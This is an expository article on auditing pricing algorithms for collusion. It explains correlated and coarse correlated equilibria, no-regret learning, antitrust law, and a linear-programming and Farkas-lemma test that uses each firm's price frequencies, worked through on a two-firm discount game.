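# Testing pricing algorithms for correlated equilibrium and collusion from price frequencies

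## Pricing agents, price records and the kinds of equilibrium

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that sets a firm's prices. Some follow a fixed rule, such as matching the cheapest rival. Others learn by trying different prices and gradually moving towards those that earned more. When competing firms all use pricing algorithms, what each program earns depends on the prices the others set, so the market is a game in the economist's sense, with the programs as players. Competition authorities want to know whether the programs play this game competitively.

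Competition authorities traditionally look for an agreement between sellers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has prohibited merchants from meeting to fix prices for well over a century, and that an authority wins its case by proving they met. Learning algorithms don't meet, so anyone who wants to judge them has to start from the prices they charged.

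How much an auditor can learn this way depends on the records. Suppose two firms each choose between a high price and a low one every day for 1,000 days. A full record lists both prices for every day. A poorer record shows only that firm 1 charged its high price on 600 days and firm 2 on 500, not whether those were the same days. These shares, 60% and 50%, are the firms' *price frequencies* (statisticians call them marginals). The *joint frequencies* are the shares of days on which each combination of prices occurred. An auditor can add up joint frequencies to get the price frequencies, but can't recover the joint frequencies from the price frequencies alone.

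Poor records of this kind arise in procurement. Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick (2026), in *In Search of Lost Correlation*, imagine an analyst looking for collusion in a series of government-regulated auctions who has each firm's bid history but not the joint history, which is confidential. The US Federal Trade Commission has been pressing Delta, Uber, Target and half a dozen other companies to explain how they set individualized prices, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*. That inquiry concerns personal data, not collusion, but an authority that asked each firm separately about its price levels might get only one histogram per firm, with no dates for matching prices across firms. For such cases, Chambers and colleagues proved a theorem that determines which price frequencies could have come from a correlated equilibrium of a known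 game.

### The discount game

A *stage game* is one period of price competition taken alone, with its payoffs and with no past or future. Write $a_i$ for the price firm $i$ charges, $a_{-i}$ for the prices of all the others, and $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the profit firm $i$ then makes. Let $q(a)$ be the joint frequency of the price combination $a$. Firm $i$'s price frequencies are then

$$m_i(a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} q(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

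Most of the argument uses a small example in which two firms each choose, every period, between a High price and a discounted Low price. In each cell, the first number is firm 1's profit and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2: High | Firm 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: High** | 6, 6 | 4, 7 |
| **Firm 1: Low** | 7, 4 | 3, 3 |

A shop does better by discounting when its rival keeps the High price (7 against 6). When the rival discounts, the shop does better by keeping the High price and selling to its remaining customers (4) than by discounting too (3). Game theorists call this pattern Chicken.

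Now suppose each firm charged High in exactly half of all periods. Different histories could produce these same price frequencies. The firms may have moved together, both charging High half the time and Low the other half, and earned 4.5 each on average. They may have alternated, one charging High while the other charged Low, and averaged 5.5 each. Or each may have set its price by tossing its own coin, so that each of the four price combinations came up a quarter of the time, and averaged 5.

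### Nash equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium* the firms choose independently of one another and none gains by changing its own choice. Independence means that the joint frequencies are products, $q(a)=\prod_j m_j(a_j)$. The incentive condition is that for every firm $i$, every price $a_i$ it actually uses and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\neq i} m_j(a_j)\Big)\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

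The discount game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, which can be read from the table, one firm charges High and the other Low, and either firm would lose 1 by changing its price alone. The third is mixed. If the rival charges High with probability $x$, a firm earns $6x+4(1-x)=4+2x$ from High and $7x+3(1-x)=3+4x$ from Low. These are equal only at $x=1/2$, so each firm charges High with probability $1/2$ and earns 5 on average. Both firms charging High in every period is not an equilibrium of the stage game, since either could gain 1 by switching to Low.

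An analyst who knows the payoffs can check for Nash equilibrium from each firm's price frequencies alone, because the firms price independently in a Nash equilibrium and the joint frequencies are therefore the product of the separate ones. If the firms' prices may be correlated, the analyst can no longer work out the joint frequencies this way.

### Correlated equilibrium

The usual way to introduce correlation is through a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of prices at random, according to joint frequencies $q$ that everyone knows, and then tells each firm privately which price it should charge. A firm that hears "High" learns something about what its rival has probably heard. If no firm ever gains by charging a price other than the one it was told, $q$ is a *correlated equilibrium*. Formally, for every firm $i$ and every pair of prices $a_i$ and $a_i'$,

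$$\sum_{a_{-i}} q(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) describes Nash equilibria as the special case of correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from its own.

In the discount game the inequality has four instances. Write $q_{HL}$ for the frequency with which firm 1 charges High and firm 2 Low, and so on. When firm 1 hears "High", switching to Low gains it 1 if the rival is at High and costs it 1 if the rival is at Low, so obedience requires $q_{HL}\ge q_{HH}$. When it hears "Low", the same reckoning gives $q_{LH}\ge q_{LL}$. Firm 2's conditions are $q_{LH}\ge q_{HH}$ and $q_{HL}\ge q_{LL}$. Together they say that neither High-High nor Low-Low may be more frequent than either of the mixed outcomes:

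$$\max(q_{HH},q_{LL})\ \le\ \min(q_{HL},q_{LH}).$$

Firms that take turns pass the test, with half the weight on each mixed outcome and none elsewhere. Firms that toss independent coins also pass. Firms that move in step fail badly because they never reach a mixed outcome.

Some correlated equilibria pay better than any Nash equilibrium or any alternation between Nash equilibria. Suppose the mediator chooses High-High, High-Low and Low-High with probability one third each. A firm told "Low" knows its rival is at High, so it earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by disobeying. A firm told "High" considers its rival equally likely to be at High or Low, so it expects $(6+4)/2=5$ from obeying and $(7+3)/2=5$ from discounting, and has no reason to disobey. Each firm averages $17/3\approx 5.67$, compared with 5.5 from taking turns. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and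 Ray, 2024) reports a formula for Chicken games which implies that this is the most the two firms can earn jointly in any correlated equilibrium of the discount game. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the classic illustration, in which a clash pays both players nothing and the same three-way draw yields 5 each.

Firms can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Aumann proved that if players start from common beliefs about the world and each maximises its expected payoff given its private information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Anything the firms observe can serve as the signal, including the weather or their shared history of past prices. For a regulator, this means that a correlated equilibrium may come from a coordinating middleman or from ordinary firms making sensible use of what they know.

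Price frequencies are *compatible* when at least one correlated equilibrium could have produced them. "Half High, half High" is compatible in the discount game because taking turns is a correlated equilibrium with exactly those frequencies. These frequencies remain compatible even if the firms actually always matched each other's prices.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A weaker condition changes the moment at which a firm may walk away. Before hearing any recommendation, each firm must either hand its pricing over to the mediator for good or commit to one fixed price for all periods. The joint frequencies $q$ are a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if handing over is at least as good, that is, if for every firm $i$ and every fixed price $a_i'$

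$$\sum_{a} q(a)\big[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Summing the inequalities for correlated equilibrium over all recommendations $a_i$ gives this one, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. Forges and Ray note that the converse also holds when there are only two prices. A firm that commits to High for ever changes its behaviour only in the periods when it would have been told "Low", so it gains exactly what it would gain by disobeying "Low". The two notions therefore coincide in the discount game, which has only two prices.

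With three actions they come apart. Forges and Ray reproduce a game devised by Moulin and Vial in 1978:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is Top-Left, worth 3 to each player. If a mediator instead picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability, each player averages 4 by following the mediator, while the best fixed action yields only 8/3, so both would agree in advance to follow. But a row player who is told "Bottom" knows that the other has been told "Right", and would rather play Top and get 4 than obey and get 2. The scheme therefore works only if the players commit to following the mediator before they hear their recommendations.

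In pricing, the gap between coarse correlated equilibrium and correlated equilibrium can be wide. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which the seller with the lowest price takes all the demand. It proves that when two firms have equal costs, there is always a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each earns a fixed share of monopoly profit, but profits in every correlated equilibrium approach zero as the steps between possible prices get smaller. An auditor who tested only for coarse correlated equilibrium would let through high prices that correlated equilibrium rules out.

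### Regret, and why learning leads to these equilibria

There is no obvious reason why a pair of programs should play any equilibrium. The best argument that they might runs through *regret*, which measures how much a firm could have gained, looking back, from pricing differently. Let $a^t$ be the prices charged in period $t$, and let there be $T$ periods. *External regret* compares the firm's actual profit with the best single price it could have charged throughout:

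$$R_i^{\text{ext}}(T)=\max_{k}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(k,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big].$$

*Swap regret*, also known as calibrated regret, allows a separate replacement for each price the firm used. With $\phi$ standing for any rule that assigns a substitute to every price,

$$R_i^{\text{swap}}(T)=\max_{\phi}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big].$$

A single fixed price is one such rule, so swap regret is always at least as large as external regret. For the firms that moved in step in the discount game, external regret is 0.5 per period, because charging Low throughout would have gained 1 per period in the High-High half, and charging High throughout would have gained the same in the Low-Low half. Their swap regret is 1 per period, because a firm that charged Low whenever it had charged High, and High whenever it had charged Low, would have gained 1 in every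 period. Both measures hold the rival's prices fixed, so they ignore how the rival would have responded to a different price.

The connection with equilibrium is mostly bookkeeping. Take all the periods in which firm $i$ charged $j$, and ask what it would have gained on average by charging $k$ instead. Sorting those periods by what the rivals charged gives

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} q_T(j,a_{-i})\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(j,a_{-i})\big],$$

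where $q_T$ are the joint frequencies over the $T$ periods. Apart from the sign, this is the left-hand side of the inequality that defines correlated equilibrium. From this identity Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, derive that joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every such regret, for every firm, goes to zero. If only external regret vanishes for every firm, the joint frequencies approach the coarse correlated equilibria instead.

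Showing that firms can eliminate their regret is harder. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) assumes that each player forecasts the other's next move and plays a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts must be *calibrated*, as a weather forecaster's are if it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. In every period in which a firm charged High, High was a best reply to its forecast. A price that is a best reply to each of several forecasts is also a best reply to their average, and calibration ensures that this average matches the rival's actual behaviour over those periods. High was therefore a best reply to what the rival actually did, as correlated equilibrium requires. The paper also shows that a player can produce calibrated forecasts with a randomised method, however the opponent behaves.

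The procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell is cruder and closer to something a programmer might write. In each period a player either repeats its last action or switches to another, with a probability proportional to how much better it would have done had it always made that switch in the past. If everyone plays this way, joint frequencies converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The player must know its own payoff function and the history of everyone's actions. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, removes both requirements. Its modified procedure can be followed by a player who sees only its own actions and the payoffs they brought, which is roughly the position of a program that knows little beyond its own sales. Any limit point of play is still a correlated equilibrium of the stage game.

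These results guarantee convergence to the set of correlated equilibria, not to any point in it, so the frequencies may never settle. Foster and Vohra show that, for almost every game, each correlated equilibrium is the limit of some calibrated way of learning, so learning does not restrict play to a small part of the set. Under regret-matching, joint frequencies that do not converge to a pure Nash equilibrium must keep leaving the set, though by ever smaller amounts. An auditor who required the frequencies to lie exactly in the set at a given date would therefore reject some no-regret learners.

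The condition also has to hold for every firm. Maiti and colleagues construct a duopoly in which prices stay high even though one firm has no swap regret in the long run, because the other meets only the weaker condition of no external regret. A commercial pricing program may come with no guarantee about either kind of regret, and learning agents have reached high prices in simulated markets.

### Three senses of collusion

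People who worry about collusion by algorithms do not always worry about the same thing. Often they mean simply that prices are *supra-competitive*, above the Nash equilibrium price of the stage game. A common yardstick is the *collusion index*,

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}},$$

where $\pi$ is average profit, $\pi^N$ profit in the Nash equilibrium and $\pi^M$ profit under monopoly. It is 0 at the Nash level and 1 when the firms do as well as a monopolist would. The index needs a clear Nash benchmark, and the discount game shows what happens without one. Firms that take turns earn 5.5 each. Measured against the mixed equilibrium, which pays 5, their index is $(5.5-5)/(6-5)=0.5$. But taking turns is just an alternation between the other two Nash equilibria, and against their average profit of 5.5 the index is zero.

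Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, thinks it is a mistake to equate high prices with collusion. For example, firms could lobby the government for a price floor, which would make prices supra-competitive without collusion. He uses the word only for strategies that contain a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a firm that keeps its price high can expect its rivals to do the same in the future, and a firm that undercuts them can expect retaliation. Collusion is *tacit* when firms sustain such a scheme through the way they respond to each other, without an agreement.

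One of Harrington's examples of such a scheme carries over to the discount game. Each program charges High if both firms charged the same price last period, and Low if their prices differed. If both start at High, they stay there. A firm that undercuts earns 7 today and 3 tomorrow, when both charge Low, before the High price returns. A firm that goes along earns 6 in both periods. If a firm values tomorrow's profit at $\delta$ times today's, undercutting is not profitable as long as $6+6\delta\ge 7+3\delta$, or $\delta\ge 1/3$. The punishment is credible under the same condition, since a firm that charged High during it would earn 4 instead of 3 today but delay the return to High by another period. Swap regret is still 1, because it counts the gain from undercutting in the stage game and ignores the lower profit that follows.

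Collusion also has a legal meaning. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, as judges now read it, forbids competitors to *agree* to limit competition, and Article 101 of the EU treaty likewise covers agreements and concerted practices. American courts have described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", but Harrington stresses that they care how the minds met and have almost always wanted evidence that the firms communicated. A firm that raises its price merely hoping that rivals will follow does not break the law. As an appeals judge, Stephen Breyer thought such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. On Harrington's reading, supra-competitive prices and collusion in his own sense are both legal, and only certain ways of arriving at collusion are illegal. He concludes that programs which learn to collude with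 no human involvement do not violate Section 1. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) finds a similar gap in EU law where self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without an explicit agreement.

In the third quarter of 2026, the US Justice Department continued to insist that existing Sherman Act principles apply in full to conduct carried out through new technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). It also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software. An official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. This advice concerns information passing between firms, which is close to the communication that courts have always looked for. If two pricing programs had each learned from their own firm's sales, an investigator would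 find no such exchange.

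## How the test works

The theorem that Chambers and colleagues proved in March 2026 takes two inputs: the profit each firm makes at every combination of prices, and each firm's price frequencies. It assumes the frequencies are exact, with no allowance for sampling error. To find out whether the frequencies are compatible with a correlated equilibrium, the analyst can search for one that produces them, or she can check whether an outsider who knows no more than the analyst could make money by advising the firms. By the theorem, the search fails exactly when the outsider can profit.

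### Searching for joint frequencies

The unknowns are the joint frequencies $q(a)$, one for each combination of prices. For every firm $i$ and all prices $a_i$ and $a_i'$, they must satisfy

$$q(a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{a_{-i}}q(a_i,a_{-i})=m_i(a_i),\qquad \sum_{a_{-i}}q(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

The equations require $q$ to agree with the records, and the last set of inequalities requires it to be a correlated equilibrium. Since the payoffs are known, every condition is linear in $q$, so the test is a linear program. A solver either finds joint frequencies that meet all the conditions or shows that none exist.

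With $n$ firms and $k$ prices each, there are $k^n$ unknowns, $nk$ equations and $nk(k-1)$ incentive inequalities. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) gives the counts of unknowns and incentive inequalities for firms with different numbers of prices. If firm $i$ has $d_i$ prices, there are $\prod_i d_i$ unknowns and $\sum_i d_i(d_i-1)$ incentive inequalities.

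| | Unknowns | Frequency equations | Incentive inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 firms, 2 prices | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 firms, 3 prices | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 firms, 10 prices | 100,000 | 50 | 450 |
| 10 firms, 10 prices | 10 billion | 100 | 900 |

As the number of firms grows, the number of unknowns grows much faster than the number of conditions, but few of the unknowns need to be positive. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) uses the basic linear programming principle that a corner of the feasible region has no more positive coordinates than there are constraints. Applied to the test, this means that compatible frequencies always have a supporting equilibrium with at most $n(k^2-1)+1$ price combinations. For ten firms with ten prices each, that is at most 991 of the ten billion possible combinations, but the analyst still has to find them.

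Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* points out that an algorithm can be fast relative to its input only because the input is astronomically long. The paper therefore studies games that have a short description, and gives a fast algorithm that finds some correlated equilibrium in a broad class of them. Finding the correlated equilibrium that maximises a given linear function is NP-hard in many of the same games, so no known method is fast in every case. The frequency test looks more like this harder task, because it needs an equilibrium with the right frequencies. An exception relevant to pricing is when a firm's profit depends only on its own price and on how many rivals charge each price. The paper shows how to write the equilibrium conditions for such games as a linear program of moderate size, and an analyst can add the frequency equations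 to it.

### The outside observer

A hypothetical observer knows the payoffs and the price frequencies but never sees which prices occurred together. She offers each firm a contract. When the mediator tells firm $i$ to charge $a_i$, the firm pays her a fee $f_i(a_i)$ and follows her advice instead, charging $a_i'$ with probability $\eta_i(a_i,a_i')$. She may advise a firm to keep the mediator's price. If the fee is negative, she pays the firm.

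Suppose each firm judges the advice as if its rivals kept to their original prices. At the price combination $a$, the firms' gains from the advice then add up to

$$S_\eta(a)=\sum_i\sum_{a_i'}\eta_i(a_i,a_i')\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big].$$

The firms accept the contract if the fees never exceed this surplus,

$$\sum_i f_i(a_i)\ \le\ S_\eta(a)\qquad\text{for every } a,$$

and the observer makes money on average if

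$$\sum_i\sum_{a_i}m_i(a_i)f_i(a_i)\ >\ 0.$$

Chambers and colleagues proved that price frequencies are compatible with a correlated equilibrium if and only if no acceptable contract makes money on average.

Each firm's fee $f_i$ depends only on its own price, so the observer can compute the fee's average from the frequencies of that firm's prices. She can therefore calculate her expected profit exactly without knowing how the firms' prices were correlated. If that profit is positive, it is positive for every joint history that fits the records.

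The paper illustrates the theorem with a coordination game. The row player chooses T or B, and the column player chooses L, M or R. Each of them earns 9 if they choose T and L, 1 if they choose B and M, and nothing otherwise.

Column should never play R, which always earns nothing. A coin toss between L and M earns 4.5 on average against T and 0.5 against B. If column does play R, the observer advises the coin toss and charges 0.5 for it, so any record in which R appears is incompatible. (The paper's own table of surpluses has 1/2 for both T and B. The entry for T should be 9/2, but a fee of 1/2 is safe either way.)

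Records can also fail when every action in them is sensible in some circumstances. Suppose row plays T and B half the time each, while column plays L a quarter of the time and M three quarters. Column earns something from M only when row plays B, and row doesn't play B often enough to justify so much M. The observer advises column to play L whenever it would have played M. Column gains 9 by this if row is at T and loses 1 if row is at B. The observer charges column 9 for every M and pays row 10 for every B. At (T, M) her fees come to 9, at (B, M) to −1, at (T, L) to 0 and at (B, L) to −10. The corresponding surpluses are 9, −1, 0 and 0, so the contract is acceptable, and her expected profit is

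$$\tfrac34\cdot 9-\tfrac12\cdot 10=\tfrac74 .$$

A direct search for the joint frequencies leads to the same verdict. Let $t$ be the frequency of (T, M). The records then fix everything else:

$$q_{TL}=\tfrac12-t,\qquad q_{BM}=\tfrac34-t,\qquad q_{BL}=t-\tfrac14 .$$

Because $q_{BL}$ can't be negative, $t$ is at least 1/4. But column obeys "M" only if $q_{BM}\ge 9q_{TM}$, which means $\tfrac34-t\ge 9t$, or $t\le 3/40$. No value of $t$ meets both conditions.

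If column plays M with frequency $y$ and L otherwise, and row still splits its time equally, the same two conditions become $t\ge y-\tfrac12$ and $t\le y/10$. Both can hold only if $y\le 5/9$. With the fees unchanged, the observer's profit is $9y-5$, so she makes money exactly when M is too frequent for both conditions to hold.

She pays row, who gets no advice, because column would not accept the contract alone. At (B, M), column loses 1 by switching and also owes a fee of 9. Row can pass on the 10 it received, so that both break even. Chambers and colleagues allow for such side payments by assuming that the players value money linearly and can agree in advance on transfers that sum to zero at every combination of actions. The acceptance condition therefore adds up gains and fees across all the players.

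The test would be far weaker without the transfers, because each firm would have to come out ahead on its own, whatever its rivals charged. The observer could then collect a positive fee only on a price that earns less than some alternative against every combination of rival prices. The discount game has no such price, so every record would pass, including one in which both firms always charge High.

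### The proof

One direction takes only an average. Suppose a correlated equilibrium $q$ has the recorded frequencies, and take any acceptable contract. Weight the acceptance condition at each price combination by $q(a)$ and add up. Since $f_i$ depends only on firm $i$'s own price, the fees average to the observer's expected profit, so

$$\sum_i\sum_{a_i}m_i(a_i)f_i(a_i)\ \le\ \sum_i\sum_{a_i}\sum_{a_i'}\eta_i(a_i,a_i')\sum_{a_{-i}}q(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

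The innermost sum is what firm $i$ gains by charging $a_i'$ whenever the mediator recommends $a_i$. In a correlated equilibrium this gain is never positive, and the probabilities $\eta_i$ are never negative. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, and so is the observer's profit.

For the other direction, the proof has to produce a profitable contract whenever the search for $q$ fails. It does so with Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear conditions. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, gives the version that fits this case, which is also the one Farkas published in 1902. Either the system

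$$Ax=b,\quad Bx\le c,\quad x\ge 0$$

has a solution, or there are multipliers $p$ and $r$ with

$$pA+rB\ge 0,\quad r\ge 0,\quad p\cdot b+r\cdot c<0,$$

and never both. Border also passes on a helpful way of thinking about a related theorem, due to Kuhn: when a system has no solution, the multipliers are weights that expose the contradiction once someone applies them to the conditions and adds up.

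The coordination game shows the weights at work. Column never plays R, so the equation for M is $q_{TM}+q_{BM}=\tfrac34$ and the equation for B is $q_{BL}+q_{BM}=\tfrac12$. Multiply them by the observer's fees, 9 and −10, and add:

$$9q_{TM}-q_{BM}-10q_{BL}=\tfrac74 .$$

Column's incentive condition implies that the first two terms sum to at most zero, and the third term can't be positive. The sum of all three is therefore at most zero, but it would have to equal 7/4, the observer's profit, which is a contradiction.

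In general, $x$ is the list of joint frequencies, $A$ and $b$ hold the frequency equations, and $B$ holds the incentive inequalities with their signs reversed, so that $c=0$. If there is no solution, Farkas' lemma supplies a multiplier $\lambda_i(a_i)$ of either sign for each frequency equation and a multiplier $\eta_i(a_i,a_i')\ge 0$ for each incentive inequality, such that

$$\sum_i\lambda_i(a_i)+\sum_i\sum_{a_i'}\eta_i(a_i,a_i')\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every } a,$$

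$$\sum_i\sum_{a_i}m_i(a_i)\lambda_i(a_i)<0 .$$

Setting $f_i=-\lambda_i$ turns these into the acceptance condition and the condition for a positive profit. Each unknown $q(a)$ appears in every firm's conditions, so the lemma yields one inequality per price combination that combines all the firms' terms, rather than a separate one for each firm. To match the algebra, the economic interpretation must therefore allow firms to pool their gains through transfers.

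The multipliers $\eta_i(a_i,\cdot)$ are not yet probabilities, since they need not add up to 1. Chambers and colleagues explain how to fix this most fully in their proof for Nash equilibrium. They find the firm and price for which the advice to switch has the largest total weight, and divide *all* the multipliers and *all* the fees by that total. Both conditions still hold, because every term in them is divided by the same positive number. For each firm and price, the weights on switching to other prices now add up to at most 1. The remaining probability goes to the advice "keep your price", which creates no surplus and so doesn't affect either condition. Dividing each firm's weights by that firm's own total would not work, since the acceptance condition mixes terms from different firms. The largest total can't be zero, because then the observer would never advise a switch, the fees could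 never add up to more than zero, and she could not have made a profit.

If the observer knew the joint frequencies, her best advice would gain each firm exactly its swap regret. She has only the records, so she must allow for the least favourable joint frequencies that fit them. By the minimax theorem, her highest guaranteed profit is therefore the smallest total swap regret across the firms that any history with those price frequencies could have produced. In the coordination game this is 7/4. A regulator who finds such a profit knows that the firms' missed gains total at least that much per period, where each firm's gain is calculated with the others' actions held fixed. Changing the units of payoff changes the figure but not the verdict, because, as Brandenburg and colleagues show, adding a constant to any firm's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the set of correlated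 equilibria unchanged.

### The compatible range in the discount game

Suppose both firms charge High with the same frequency $x$. The two mixed outcomes, in which one firm charges High and the other Low, must then be equally frequent. If each has frequency $s$, the remaining frequencies are $q_{HH}=x-s$ and $q_{LL}=1-x-s$. In a correlated equilibrium of this game, neither High-High nor Low-Low may be more frequent than either mixed outcome, so

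$$x-s\le s,\qquad 1-x-s\le s,$$

and since no frequency can be negative, $s\le x$ and $s\le 1-x$. A suitable $s$ exists exactly when

$$\tfrac12\max(x,1-x)\ \le\ \min(x,1-x),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tfrac13\le x\le\tfrac23 .$$

At $x=1/2$, any $s$ from 1/4 (independent coins) to 1/2 (taking turns) satisfies the conditions. At $x=2/3$, only $s=1/3$ does. This is an equal three-way draw between High-High, High-Low and Low-High, and it earns each firm an average of 17/3. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden list the same draw for a game of Chicken with other payoffs, because the conditions depend only on a firm's gains from switching, which are the same in both games. If both firms charge High 80% of the time, they must both charge High in at least 60% of periods, which leaves at most 20% for each mixed outcome, too little to satisfy the conditions.

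The set of compatible frequencies is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two compatible records is also compatible. This helps in finding the set when the firms differ. Suppose the correlated equilibria $q$ and $q'$ have price frequencies $m$ and $m'$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)q'$ has price frequencies $\alpha m+(1-\alpha)m'$, and it still satisfies the incentive inequalities because they are linear. So if two records from markets with the same payoffs each pass the test, they also pass when pooled.

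The weights have to be the same for every firm. In the discount game, "firm 1 always High, firm 2 always Low" is compatible, and so is the reverse. Combining firm 1's prices from the first record with firm 2's prices from the second gives a record in which both firms always charge High, and that record is not compatible.

The set of compatible price frequencies is never empty, since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and Nash frequencies are compatible. The correlated equilibria form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Price frequencies are a linear projection of joint frequencies, so the compatible set is a polytope too. Rudov and colleagues, who apply such projections to payoffs, point out that every corner of a projection comes from a corner of the original. An analyst who knows the corner equilibria can therefore map out all the compatible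 frequencies.

Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, found that two-player, two-action games of this kind have five corner equilibria. In the discount game they are the three Nash equilibria, the three-way draw that leaves out Low-Low, and the three-way draw that leaves out High-High. If $x$ and $y$ are the frequencies with which firm 1 and firm 2 charge High, the five corners project to

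$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\quad (\tfrac23,\tfrac23),\quad (\tfrac13,\tfrac13).$$

The compatible set is the smallest convex region that contains these points:

$$1\le 2x+y\le 2,\qquad 1\le x+2y\le 2 .$$

This region is a diamond that covers one third of all possible pairs of frequencies. A record in which the firms charge High 60% and 50% of the time lies inside it, while one with 90% and 30% lies outside because $2x+y=2.1$, which is above the limit of 2. If firm 1 charges High 90% of the time, firm 2 can charge High at most 20% of the time for the record to stay in the diamond.

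An outside observer can test each side of the diamond by offering the firms a contract. For $2x+y\le 2$, she advises firm 2 to charge Low whenever it would have charged High. Firm 2 gains 1 from this if firm 1 charges High and loses 1 if firm 1 charges Low. She charges firm 2 a fee of 1 for every High and pays firm 1 a fee of 2 for every Low. Her net receipts are 1 at High-High, −1 when only firm 2 charges High, 0 when only firm 1 does, and −2 at Low-Low, so they never exceed firm 2's gain from the advice. Her expected profit is $y-2(1-x)=2x+y-2$, which is positive exactly when the record lies beyond that side. Swapping the firms, High and Low, or both gives the contracts for the other three sides.

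Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004) proved in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* that all Nash equilibria lie on the boundary of the polytope of correlated equilibria. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each firm independently chooses High half the time, and these price frequencies are the exact centre of the diamond. An analyst with the joint frequencies would therefore place this equilibrium on the boundary, but one with only the price frequencies would place it as far inside as possible.

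### Fees for the Nash test

An analyst can test for Nash equilibrium from price frequencies without an outside observer, but Chambers and colleagues prove a matching theorem for it, which isolates the effect of allowing correlation. The observer may now set fees $t_i(a)$ that depend on the whole combination of prices. She makes money if

$$\sum_a\Big(\prod_i m_i(a_i)\Big)\sum_i t_i(a)\ >\ 0,$$

and the fees must again add up to no more than the surplus at every combination. Price frequencies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no such scheme makes money.

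The proof needs only one change, in the conditions on $q$. For Nash equilibrium, these fix every joint frequency at the product of the separate frequencies. This gives one equation for each price combination, and Farkas' lemma attaches a multiplier to each equation, which becomes the new fee. Since the observer can now charge the entire surplus wherever it arises, she profits whenever any firm has a profitable deviation against rivals who price independently.

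Suppose two firms each charge High 60% of the time. If they choose independently, a firm earns $4+2(0.6)=5.2$ on average from High and $3+4(0.6)=5.4$ from Low. The observer advises both to charge Low instead of High. She collects 1 from each firm that would have charged High if its rival is also at High, and pays the firm 1 if its rival is at Low. Her expected profit per firm is $0.36-0.24=0.12$, so the firms are not in a Nash equilibrium. If her fees may depend only on a firm's own price, she can no longer profit from the same frequencies, because 60% lies between 1/3 and 2/3. When she advises a firm to leave High, she can't tell whether the advice will help or hurt in that period, and the firms may have correlated their prices so that it hurts at least as often as it helps. Chambers and colleagues suggest that frequencies that are compatible with a correlated equilibrium but not with any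 Nash equilibrium may be a sign of collusion.

### The earlier no-arbitrage condition

The idea of an outsider who profits from players' mistakes is much older than this theorem. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, took it from the theory of subjective probability, where a rational person never accepts a set of bets on which he is sure to lose. A player who picks action $j$ over action $k$ shows that he would swap the payoffs of $k$ for those of $j$. An observer may treat that swap as a bet and hold him to it, at stakes she chooses. In their example, she seals the stakes in envelopes, one for each action, and after the game each player opens the envelope for the action he took.

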